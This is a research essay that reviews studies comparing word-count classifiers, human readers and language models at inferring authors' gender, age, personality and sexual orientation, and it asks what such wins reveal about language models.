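The premise holds for gender only in a limited form. Given plenty of text or many thousands of labelled authors, a classifier that adds up word weights can beat a typical reader. With less of both, it only matches a typical reader, and a vote among attentive readers has beaten it both times one was held. The only comparison for age doesn't support the premise.

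### The PAN contests

PAN is a series of text analysis contests that has included author profiling since 2013. The organisers give every team the same labelled texts, then test the teams' programs on authors the teams haven't seen. Most years included gender, and PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) let teams use images as well as tweets. The contests show how well simple counting held up against neural networks, which can take account of word order and context. They had no human readers, so they can't show whether programs beat people.

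Adding up weak word cues worked well for a surprisingly long time. *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019) describes a contest in which 56 teams wrote programs to classify Twitter accounts as belonging to a bot, a woman or a man, using 100 tweets from each. The four best teams overall all counted n-grams, which are runs of one or more adjacent words or characters, and fed the counts to support vector machines, classifiers that in their linear form add up one weight per feature. The best team with a neural network came eleventh. A combination of n-grams had also won in 2017.

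The highest gender accuracy was 84.3% in English, from a logistic regression on n-grams, and 81.7% in Spanish. These figures are not comparable with the ones in the table above, because half of the accounts in the test were bots and programs also got credit for recognising them. One team used BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and reached 83.6% on gender in English, 0.7 percentage points below the best. The team still ranked near the bottom overall, because the ranking averaged scores over English and Spanish and the team entered only English.

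A second contest that year used much more text. Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast (2019), in *Overview of the Celebrity Profiling Task at PAN 2019*, gave eight teams the tweets of 33,836 celebrities to learn from, an average of about 2,200 tweets per person. The winners took 500 tweets from each celebrity, counted the most frequent word pairs, and used logistic regression to predict gender. They were right for 92.6% of new celebrities, while always answering "male" would have been right for 71.7%. The only team to enter a neural language model reached 86.2% on a smaller test set, on which the winners scored 93.0%. Three other teams tried neural networks, including BERT, but dropped them because the results were worse.

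The celebrities' jobs may have made gender easier to guess. Many of the men were athletes, and more of the women were performers or writers, so a program that detected talk of matches and training would often get gender right. Predicting the year of birth remained hard. The winners' answer fell within the permitted margin in only 51% of cases. That margin grew from about two years for the youngest celebrities to nine for the oldest.

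In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) returned to the data from the first PAN profiling contest and to a large collection of blogs. They compared logistic regression on weighted word counts with three pretrained neural models, which they trained further on the same labelled authors. The best neural model, RoBERTa, beat logistic regression on gender by three or four percentage points, scoring 64% against 60% on the English PAN texts and 79% against 76% on the blogs. For age, which was divided into three groups, the difference ranged from nothing on Spanish texts to nine points on English ones. Chen and colleagues thought the gain so modest that a researcher might prefer logistic regression, the simpler method, because its weights are easier to interpret.

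The difference was larger when they trained the models on one collection and tested them on the other. After training on the PAN texts, logistic regression identified the gender of bloggers with 57% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and RoBERTa with 69%. After training on the blogs and testing on the PAN texts, the scores were 51% and 55%. For age, most models did no better than a program that always picked the most common age group. Chen and colleagues also found frequent errors on topics that one group wrote about much more than the other, which suggests that the models had partly learned which group wrote about which topics in a particular collection.

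In all three studies that included human readers, the researchers trained the classifier on users from the same collection as the test users. The readers had no such training except the feedback in the Dutch game. None of the studies compared the two on a kind of text that was new to the classifier. If the classifier's accuracy fell on such text as much as it did between the PAN texts and the blogs, an ordinary reader would probably be more accurate.

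## Personality: classifiers against human judges

Researchers can check a guess about someone's gender or age against a profile or a date of birth. Personality has no such record, so the result of any comparison between classifiers and human judges depends on what the researchers accept as the right answer.

### Five traits and a questionnaire

Most of this research uses the five-factor model, or "Big Five", which places each person somewhere on five scales. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, give typical adjectives for people who score high on each:

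- extraversion: outgoing, talkative, active
- agreeableness: trusting, kind, generous
- conscientiousness: self-controlled, responsible, thorough
- neuroticism: anxious, depressive, touchy
- openness: intellectual, artistic, insightful

Most people score near the middle of each scale, so there is no separate group of extraverts for a classifier to pick out.

Researchers usually check personality predictions against the author's own score on a questionnaire, called the self-report criterion. They also use this criterion to score language models that guess personality zero-shot, so its faults affect those results too.

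One fault is random error. According to Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, people who take a Big Five questionnaire twice typically get scores that correlate at 0.65 to 0.85. Error of this kind lowers every correlation with the questionnaire:

r with the questionnaire score = r with the trait itself × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a questionnaire's reliability is between 0.65 and 0.85, the ratings of a judge who knew everyone's traits perfectly would still correlate with its scores at only 0.81 to 0.92. But unreliability explains little of a weak predictor's poor performance. With a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 with the questionnaire corresponds to only 0.45 with the trait.

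The other fault is bias. People may believe they are more considerate than they are, and a classifier trained on their answers learns to predict that flattering view. Mottus, McCrae and colleagues found that people's self-ratings correlated with ratings by someone who knew them at 0.36 to 0.65 across the five traits, with a mean of 0.49. Park and colleagues note that acquaintances can be better judges than the people themselves of traits that are easy to see or that people like to claim.

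*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) distinguishes predicting how people describe themselves from predicting how observers describe them. A program that predicts observers' descriptions well has learned what impression a text makes, including any mistakes that readers share. It could agree closely with readers and still predict the authors' own scores no better than those readers do.

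### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

The best word-based predictions of personality correlate with questionnaire scores at about 0.3 to 0.45. To see what this means, suppose that we use the predictions to sort people into those above and those below average on a trait. If the predictions and the scores both follow normal curves, the share of people on the correct side is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50% accuracy, the same as a coin toss. A correlation of 0.3 gives 60%, 0.4 gives 63%, and 0.5 gives 67%. The gain looks no larger when predicting exact scores. A correlation of 0.4 makes the typical error only 8% smaller than it would be if we guessed the average for everyone.

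Some studies report higher percentages because they test only people with extreme scores. With a correlation of 0.4, dropping the roughly two thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average raises the share of correct answers from 63% to about 74%. Schwartz and colleagues got similarly inflated figures when they did this with their own data. They warn that such a classifier is no use on new people, because one would first have to know whose scores are near the average.

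### From student essays to Facebook posts

Pennebaker and King (1999), in *Linguistic styles*, did much of the early work on personality and word use. They used the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which measures how often a text uses words from categories such as pronouns or negative emotions. They first checked that people's word use was consistent, using diaries by 15 patients in treatment for substance abuse, writing assignments by 35 students and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists.

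Pennebaker and King then analyzed essays by 838 students and found that 15 language measures fell into four groups, with the measures in each group tending to vary together. The same groups appeared in texts by another 381 students. The researchers also compared word use with five-factor questionnaires from more than 1,200 students. More neurotic students, for example, used "I", "me" and "my" more often, and more extraverted students used more positive emotion words. Pennebaker and King described the effects as modest.

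Their essays became a standard test collection. The version that later researchers used has 2,469 texts, each a person's stream of thought written down over 20 minutes. In *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*, Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007) moved from measuring associations to predicting all five traits. They used about 2,500 essays and the recorded speech of about 90 people, with features mostly from word lists.

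Word lists are limited because someone has to think of the categories in advance. LIWC has no category for parties, though "party" is one of the words that best distinguish extraverts. Finding the words from the data instead requires far more people, because most single words are rare and only weakly related to any trait. Schwartz and colleagues showed this with gender, which is easier to predict. They found seven words or phrases whose use differed reliably between men and women in a sample of 500 people, and 13,152 in a sample of 50,000.

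Schwartz and colleagues studied about 75,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality questionnaire through an application called My Personality and agreed to share their posts. Each user had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129. The researchers fitted a linear regression to three quarters of the users and tested it on the rest. Its features were 24,530 words and short phrases, along with 2,000 "topics", clusters of words that tend to occur in the same posts. The phrases captured some word order, but the regression still added up one weighted value per feature.

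The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for the LIWC categories. Adding the LIWC categories to the words, phrases and topics didn't improve the predictions. Schwartz and colleagues point out that their best result slightly exceeded what psychologists usually regard as the upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour.

The same posts and features predicted gender and age far better. Schwartz and colleagues identified gender correctly for 91.9% of users, and their age predictions correlated with true age at 0.84. A lack of text or training data therefore can't explain the weak results for personality. Error in the questionnaires explains some of the gap, but by the formula above, it could reduce a correlation of 0.84 to 0.4 only if the questionnaires' reliability were below 0.25.

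Park and colleagues developed the method further, training it on 66,732 users and testing it on another 4,824, for whom the average correlation was 0.38. This result does not independently confirm the earlier one, because both studies used the same application and nearly the same months of posts, so most of the users were probably the same people.

The users had chosen how many questions to answer, which gives a rough check on how much the questionnaire affects the correlations. The average correlation was 0.34 for users who had answered 20 questions and 0.41 for those who had answered 100. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates a questionnaire's reliability to its length, would predict this gap if the short version had a reliability of about 0.61 and the long one about 0.89. Correcting the 0.41 for the remaining measurement error would raise it only to about 0.44. The two groups may also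 have differed in other ways, and a questionnaire with 336 questions didn't raise the correlations further.

The classifier's errors were partly systematic. Its predictions from posts written six months apart correlated at 0.70, so it was much more consistent than accurate. It also exaggerated the link between agreeableness and conscientiousness, which correlated at 0.17 in the users' own answers but at 0.44 in its predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that both predictions relied on the same words, such as "great" and "wonderful" for high scores and "damn" for low ones. A person who swears a lot but meets every deadline would probably get too low a score for conscientiousness.

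### Friends as the human baseline

Park and colleagues compared their classifier with the users' friends. For 745 users, a friend had answered ten questions about the user's personality, two for each trait. The table shows how well the friends and the classifier predicted these users' own scores, along with Schwartz and colleagues' results for their larger sample.

| Trait | Schwartz and colleagues, word categories | Schwartz and colleagues, words, phrases and topics | Park and colleagues, language of 745 users | Park and colleagues, friends of the same users |
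|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On average the classifier reached 0.39 and the friends 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier was clearly better on only one trait, openness.

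Two questions also give a poor measure of how agreeable a friend thinks someone is. Park and colleagues say that friends and relatives usually reach 0.40 to 0.60 in other studies, and they attribute the low figure in theirs to the short form. They conclude that language predicts people's own scores slightly less well than someone who knows them well.

The friends' ratings and the classifier's also reflected different information. They correlated at only 0.24, and their simple average predicted the users' scores better (0.45) than either did alone. The friends evidently knew things that the word counts didn't capture. They may have learned them outside Facebook, though, so this doesn't show that a careful reader could have found the same things in the posts.

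### Facebook Likes against friends and spouses

The best-known evidence that computers beat people at judging personality comes from Facebook Likes rather than text. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. Their model predicted the scores from the pages that volunteers had Liked, such as those about bands, films and products.

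The model was a LASSO regression. It gives each page a weight and predicts a person's score by adding up the weights of the pages that the person has Liked. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (true score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ |weight|

The second term regularizes the model by shrinking the weights and setting many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ removes more pages from the model. The prediction is the same sort of sum that a word-count classifier computes, with Likes in place of words.

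The predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56 on average, while ratings by their Facebook friends, made on a ten-item form, reached 0.49. These correlations correspond to correctly placing 69% and 66% of people above or below average. Of the volunteers, 17,622 had a rating from one friend and another 14,410 had ratings from two. Youyou and colleagues used the paired ratings to measure agreement between human judges, and found that it was lower than agreement between computer models.

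The model's accuracy depended on how many Likes it had. According to the University of Cambridge, where two of the researchers worked, it took this many to do better than each type of human judge:

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

An average user had about 227 Likes, enough to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

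The people and the computer worked from different evidence, so these results don't show that a classifier judges personality better than a person does. People relied on their familiarity with the volunteer, while the computer used Likes (Stanford University, 2015). A work colleague may know how someone behaves in meetings but nothing about their taste in music. If the colleague had also seen the list of Likes, the result might have been different. The study also doesn't measure what anyone can infer from writing, since a Like contains none of the user's own words.

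The model also had the advantage of training on thousands of people's answers to the same questionnaire that was used to score the judgments. The friends had no such training, and they had to describe the volunteer in ten answers. Judgments were scored against the volunteer's own answers, so if a volunteer's view of themselves was wrong, a friend who saw the truth was scored as wrong.

Youyou and colleagues partly answer this last point. Their model's personality scores also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores. A model that had only learned how people flatter themselves in questionnaires shouldn't be able to do this. But Likes can directly reveal some of these outcomes. Liking a politician's page, for example, reveals a political attitude, and some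 of that information may end up in a score meant to measure openness.

The friends' accuracy is itself uncertain. It was 0.49 here but 0.32 in the study by Park and colleagues, though both groups of friends answered just ten questions about Facebook users. Because both forms were equally short, measurement error could explain the difference only if the 0.49 has already been corrected for it. Extending the Spearman-Brown estimate above to two questions per trait gives a reliability of about 0.44, which would reduce a correlation of 0.49 to 0.32. If the 0.49 has not been corrected, the friends in one study must have known the users much better.

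### What is missing: readers of the same posts

Three studies tested human readers and a classifier on gender, using tweets by the same people and scoring both against the same answers. None of the Facebook studies of personality made this comparison. Schwartz and colleagues used no human judges, while Park and colleagues and Youyou and colleagues used people who already knew the user. A direct test would require strangers to read the same posts as the classifier and then answer the questionnaire on the author's behalf. Reading an average user's 4,100 words would take about a quarter of an hour.

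People can learn something about personality from language. Park and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker as evidence that human judges can do this accurately. But that study followed the everyday speech of 96 people for two days, and accuracy with speech may not carry over to essays, blogs or posts.

For personality, the first premise of the deflationary argument rests on an indirect comparison. The classifier did at least as well as friends who answered the same short form, and a stranger usually knows less about someone than a friend does. If friends reach 0.32 on such a form, strangers with only text might well score lower.

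There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a stranger who reads two years of someone's posts may learn things that a Facebook friend never noticed. Second, the classifier clearly beat friends only on openness, a trait that shows in what people write about. Schwartz and colleagues found that open people used words like "art", "universe" and "soul" more often, and a reader would see those words too. The friends may have done badly on openness because they had never talked with the user about such things. If so, a stranger who read the posts could close much of the gap.

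## What a classifier's win over humans shows about language models

Word-count classifiers can beat a typical reader at guessing gender from tweets, but they haven't beaten readers at guessing age, and have done so only indirectly for personality. If they won every time, the argument that language models just add up weak word cues would be stronger, but it still wouldn't settle how a language model makes its guesses.

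### Undercutting and rebutting

Philosophers use John Pollock's terms for two ways new information can weaken a conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red and we conclude that it is red. If a reliable witness tells us the wall is white, we have direct evidence against our conclusion, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If we learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, we have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but a white wall would look red under that lamp too, so we have lost our reason for thinking it is red.

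Older classifiers such as logistic regression have beaten people at guessing hidden facts about authors, so beating people at this task is no reason to believe that a language model understands authors. But experiments on logistic regression don't show what happens inside a language model, so they aren't evidence that it lacks a model of the author.

### How far a win should move us

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. For any result,

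odds after = odds before × P(result | author modelling) / P(result | cue aggregation)

where the odds are those of author modelling against cue aggregation. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that we start at even odds, and that a language model then beats human readers at attribute inference. If this had a probability of 0.95 under author modelling and 0.80 under cue aggregation, the ratio is about 1.19, and the probability of author modelling rises from 50% to about 54%.

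The 0.80 chance that cue aggregation would beat human readers is based on the older classifiers. Someone who had never heard of them might have put that chance at only 0.20, and the same win would then have raised their probability of author modelling from 50% to 83%. Given the classifiers, the win raises it only to 54%. The third step of the deflationary argument, that a win is "no sign" of modelling minds, is therefore slightly too strong, since on these numbers a win is a very weak sign.

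Several wins over human readers add less evidence than their number suggests, because the wins aren't independent. If adding up word cues beats readers at guessing gender from tweets, it will probably beat them on blogs too, so the second win tells us little new. Ten wins with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would raise the probability from 50% to 85% if they were independent, so the actual increase would be smaller.

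A result with a probability of 0.60 under author modelling and 0.05 under cue aggregation would be much stronger evidence than a win over human readers. Its likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the probability of author modelling from 50% to about 92%. So it is more useful to look for results that cue aggregation would rarely produce than for more such wins.

The sentences "My doctor is older than my son" and "My son is older than my doctor" contain the same words, but only the second suggests that the writer is probably past middle age. A word-count classifier has to give both the same score. A system that reliably raised its estimate of the writer's age for the second sentence, and did the same with many other such pairs, would be using more than word counts.

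The 0.05 is fair only if cue aggregation means counting single words. A language model might also have learned that old people use the phrase "older than my doctor", and it could then pass this test by adding up richer cues. If we allow for that by raising the 0.05 to 0.30, the same result moves us only to 67%. Defenders of the cue-aggregation reading can add more elaborate cues after each experiment, so a fair test requires them to say in advance which cues count.

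### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have argued about a similar question since the 1950s. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of predicting how people would turn out: having a skilled person study the case and make a judgement, or combining the facts with a statistical formula. He reviewed twenty studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the formulas consistently did better. Many clinicians reacted with hostility.

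The formulas in Meehl's review were "proper" linear models, whose weights a statistician has chosen to fit the outcomes as closely as possible. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that even "improper" linear models beat expert judgement, including those that put every variable on a common scale and weight them all equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with what happened in four of his examples.

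| What they predicted | Human judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 psychology students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

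The judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and those in the last row were the committee that had admitted the students. The committee's figure is uncertain because Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

Dawes thought people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining what they see. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did predict survival.

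The largest review, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies, the two did about equally well.

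Nobody took these results to mean that the formulas had insight into patients. It would also be odd to say that Dawes's simplest formula understands marriage, since it predicts how happy a couple is just by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Yet among 27 people who kept a record, its results correlated at 0.40 with their own happiness ratings, and a later study of 28 couples found a correlation of 0.81.

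The arithmetic also explains why we can learn so little about a system's method from its accuracy. Suppose a trait is the sum of two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, with equal spread. One formula predicts the trait with X + 2Y and another with 2X + Y. Dawes uses this pair to show how similar the results of different weights can be, since the two correlate at 0.80. The formulas give more weight to different cues, but each correlates with the trait at about 0.95, so we couldn't tell from a system's accuracy which one it was using.

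Algorithms don't always predict better than people. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, untrained people predicted whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people didn't learn after each guess whether they had been right. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe world politics as hard for algorithms to predict, because much of the relevant information is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

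The probability that adding up weak word cues would beat people therefore depends on the task. It may be 0.80 for guessing gender from tweets, but it should be lower for age, because the classifier did slightly worse than a single reader in the only comparison. If a language model beat people at guessing age, that would be somewhat better evidence that it models authors than if it beat them at guessing gender, but still not strong evidence.

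### Sexual orientation from photographs

A dispute over photographs largely fits the deflationary argument. For *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski trained a program on 35,326 pictures from an American dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski suggested that the program had detected differences in facial structure caused by exposure to hormones before birth.

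Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a plainer explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman in the pictures seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian didn't, and that the average gay man wore glasses. So they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about details like these. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have beards or moustaches.

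They then tried guessing from the answers alone. Given one straight woman and one lesbian, a rule that picks the one without eyeshadow, and guesses at random if both or neither wear it, identifies the lesbian 63% of the time. A linear classifier that also used six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and working outdoors, reached 70%. That is almost the same as the network's score for women, though none of the seven answers describes the shape of a face.

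They also suspected that the classifier was using the camera angle. A picture from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they thought straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above. The face-recognition software that Wang and Kosinski used was supposed to be unaffected by such differences. But another researcher used its output to identify, without a mistake, which of 576 faces were turned to the right.

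This undercutting objection showed that grooming could account for the network's accuracy on women, but not that the network had used it. The seven answers came from different people than the photographs did, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave no comparable result for men, for whom the network had been most accurate.

Two later studies tested the claim on new or altered photographs. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, collected 20,910 pictures from dating sites and again found that a neural network could predict sexual orientation, though this time it was more accurate for women (77%) than for men (68%). A model that used only the shape of the face reached 72% for women and 62% for men, and a model given only heavily blurred pictures could also predict orientation.

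Leuner then tested some of the simpler explanations. The models' predictions stayed the same when people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or head angle, and head angle was unrelated to sexual orientation. This counts against several of the cues on the critics' list, especially camera angle. But in a passage quoted by The Register (2019), Leuner said the results left open how much the predictions depended on facial structure and how much on grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

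Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered up more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. Those pixels still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of each colour in the picture. The border shows no part of the face, so at least part of the information in such photographs is unrelated to facial structure.

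Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The studies replicated the accuracy, but they didn't confirm the explanation. An anonymous reanalysis, which the statistician Andrew Gelman published in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, also challenged the accuracy. It used the data that Kosinski and Wang had shared, and the scores fell below 57% after the records were reordered. Gelman hadn't checked the reanalysis, and the shared data contained some noise added to protect privacy.

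Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, argue that such studies take a social phenomenon out of its context. People choose their dating photographs, and what they put on Twitter, partly to show others who they are. A program that detects these signals has learned something about how groups present themselves, which it can do without modeling the individual.

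The dispute over the photographs was about which features of a picture carried the information. The dispute over language models is also about how a model combines the features it uses, and even a perfect list of those features wouldn't show how it combines them.

### People against small models at predicting the next word

The case for author modelling relies on next-word prediction, a task at which language models clearly beat people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people use a website to guess web text one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of texts.

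GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, also did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help people much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the remaining words happened to suit people better. For instance, the names they filtered out are often rare, and a model may estimate their frequency better than a person can.

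In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated how much probability people give to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 people saw two candidates at a time, one from the original text and one from a small model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, but some found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone who is bad at expressing confidence as a percentage gets a lower score.

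People still write much better than these small models do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability well over all of them. This requires knowing many details that don't affect whether a text is coherent. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that a system could beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning.

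Since models that struggle to write a coherent page have already beaten people at next-word prediction, winning can't require a deep understanding of writers.

### What the author-modelling reading can say in reply

A defender of author modelling can point out that the same reasoning applies to people. Dawes describes bootstrapping, in which researchers fit a linear formula to an expert's past judgements, then use it in place of the expert. The formulas often predicted outcomes better than the experts they imitated, including 26 of 29 clinical psychologists in one study. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a formula a "paramorphic" representation, meaning that it can reproduce a judge's answers even when the judge doesn't think by taking a weighted average.

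Nobody concludes from this that clinical psychologists have no idea what their patients are like. Likewise, if a sum of word weights gave the same answers as a language model, that wouldn't show that the language model was only adding up word weights. This reply works against anyone who treats the older classifiers as evidence that language models merely count cues. But it gives no reason to think that a language model does anything more, so it doesn't restore the evidence that the classifiers undermined.

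Defenders can also say that accuracy was never their main reason. They started from the training objective, which rewards a model for working out who is writing, and from cases such as Andreas's small network, which learned its authors' types without any labels. Someone persuaded by this might begin at 80% in favour of author modelling instead of 50%. With the invented numbers above, a win over human readers would move that person to 83%, and a sceptic from 20% to 23%. The deflationary argument doesn't refute this reply, because it doesn't address the reasons people had beforehand. But defenders who reply this way concede that the win over humans should hardly change either side's view.

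A third reply is that the older classifiers weren't accurate enough to support the argument. They beat typical readers under favourable conditions, but both times that attentive readers voted, the vote beat the classifier. A language model that beat such a vote by a wide margin would therefore do better than any of the classifiers did in those studies. This is a reasonable point, but it changes the test to a comparison between the language model and a good word-count classifier on the same texts. Even a large lead over that classifier might come from using longer phrases or having more training data.

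The most promising reply is that the formulas relied on knowledge people had supplied. Dawes insisted that a linear model can't replace the expert who decides what to look for. People chose the variables for the clinical formulas, and usually they already knew whether a high value was a good or a bad sign. A word-count classifier's words can be selected automatically, but only by using thousands of labelled texts. A zero-shot language model is given neither chosen variables nor labelled texts, so it must already have some way to connect "knees" with age.

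This difference between the two kinds of system is real, and the record of the older classifiers doesn't explain it away, but it doesn't show that the language model has a picture of the author. People often state their age or gender online and then go on writing, so the training text contains something like labels, and a model could have learned a very large table of associations from it. How much the difference matters depends partly on whether a language model without labelled examples can be as accurate as a word counter trained on thousands.

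## Language models without training examples against word-count classifiers

Language models given no labelled examples have so far predicted personality less accurately than trained word-count classifiers. Studies of gender and age have usually tested only one of the two kinds of system, and on different texts, so the scores are hard to compare.

Most of the personality tests date from 2023 and used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. More recent studies mostly used GPT-4 or small open models. These results show what earlier systems could do, and today's strongest models may well do better.

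### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires both systems to read the same texts. Schwartz and colleagues' word-based model correctly identified the gender of 91.9% of Facebook users, and GPT-3.5 reached 86% on dating-site essays. But the Facebook users had written about 4,100 words each, while GPT-3.5 saw about 300 words per person. The two scores don't show which system would be more accurate on the same 300 words.

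Researchers should also score both systems against the same questionnaire answers, since the length of a personality questionnaire alone can change the correlation. They need to train the word-count classifier on many authors, because outperforming one trained on a hundred people proves little, and to set its regularization on texts outside the test.

The language model's prompt also needs to be chosen without using the test answers. If researchers try five prompts and report the one with the best test score, that score will tend to be a little too high.

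Raw accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this (it is unrelated to the κ in the earlier formula for words that bunch):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the program would be right if it shuffled its answers among the authors at random. On a site where 93% of people are straight, a program that calls everyone straight is 93% accurate and has a κ of 0. With two groups of equal size, an accuracy of 86% gives a κ of 0.72.

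Several of the studies below report macro-F1 instead. For each group, F1 combines precision (the share of guesses naming that group that are right) with recall (the share of the group's members that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each group. With two equal groups, a program that always gives the same answer (the "majority baseline") scores 0.33, because its F1 is 0.67 for one group and 0 for the other. Guessing by coin toss scores 0.50. A program that scores between 0.33 and 0.50 therefore beats the majority baseline but does worse than random guessing.

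### What a correct guess without examples shows

If a language model guesses an attribute better than chance without examples, it must have learned the connection between the text and the attribute beforehand. But it may have learned the connection only as a stereotype. It might answer "male" whenever a text mentions a football match, and so be wrong about a woman who plays. We can't tell from a high score whether the model uses such rules. Masking parts of the text before asking for a guess tests this more directly.

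### Personality from Facebook posts

V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, tested GPT-3 and a word-based model on the same 142 Americans. Each person had answered a personality questionnaire with four questions per trait, and the researchers had 20 of each person's Facebook posts. They divided the users into high and low scorers on each trait and asked GPT-3 which group each user belonged to. The word-based model was Park and colleagues' regression on words, phrases and topics, which had learned its weights from a much larger set of Facebook users.

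The researchers tried a plain question and three prompts with extra help: a textbook definition of the trait, a list of words that people who score high or low on the trait often use, or two statements from the questionnaire.

| Method | Average macro-F1 over five traits |
|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 0.379 |
| GPT-3, plain question | 0.400 |
| GPT-3, with definition | 0.419 |
| GPT-3, with word list | 0.441 |
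| GPT-3, with questionnaire statements | 0.454 |
| Word-based regression | 0.518 |

Given the group sizes implied by the first row, a coin toss would have scored about 0.49. GPT-3 therefore beat the constant answer but not a coin toss, and the word-based model did only slightly better than a coin toss. GPT-3's answers may still have contained some information, because it described most people as open and emotionally stable, and macro-F1 penalises such lopsided answers even if the few exceptions are well chosen.

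GPT-3 did beat the word-based model on conscientiousness (0.52 against 0.39) and extraversion (0.57 against 0.52), though 142 users are too few to be confident in either difference. When V Ganesan and colleagues asked it for three levels of each trait instead of two, its average score fell to 0.23, close to the 0.21 from giving every user the same answer.

The word list came from Schwartz and colleagues' research, so this prompt gave GPT-3 some of the same cues the word counter used. For openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the list helped more than any other addition. This fits the view that the model adds up word cues, but a human reader might also find such a list useful.

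*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) used much more text. Peters and Matz took 1,000 adults from My Personality, the Facebook application behind the earlier studies, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's last 200 status updates, about 3,400 words. The models rated the updates in batches of 20, from 1 to 5 on each trait. Peters and Matz ran every rating three times and averaged the results.

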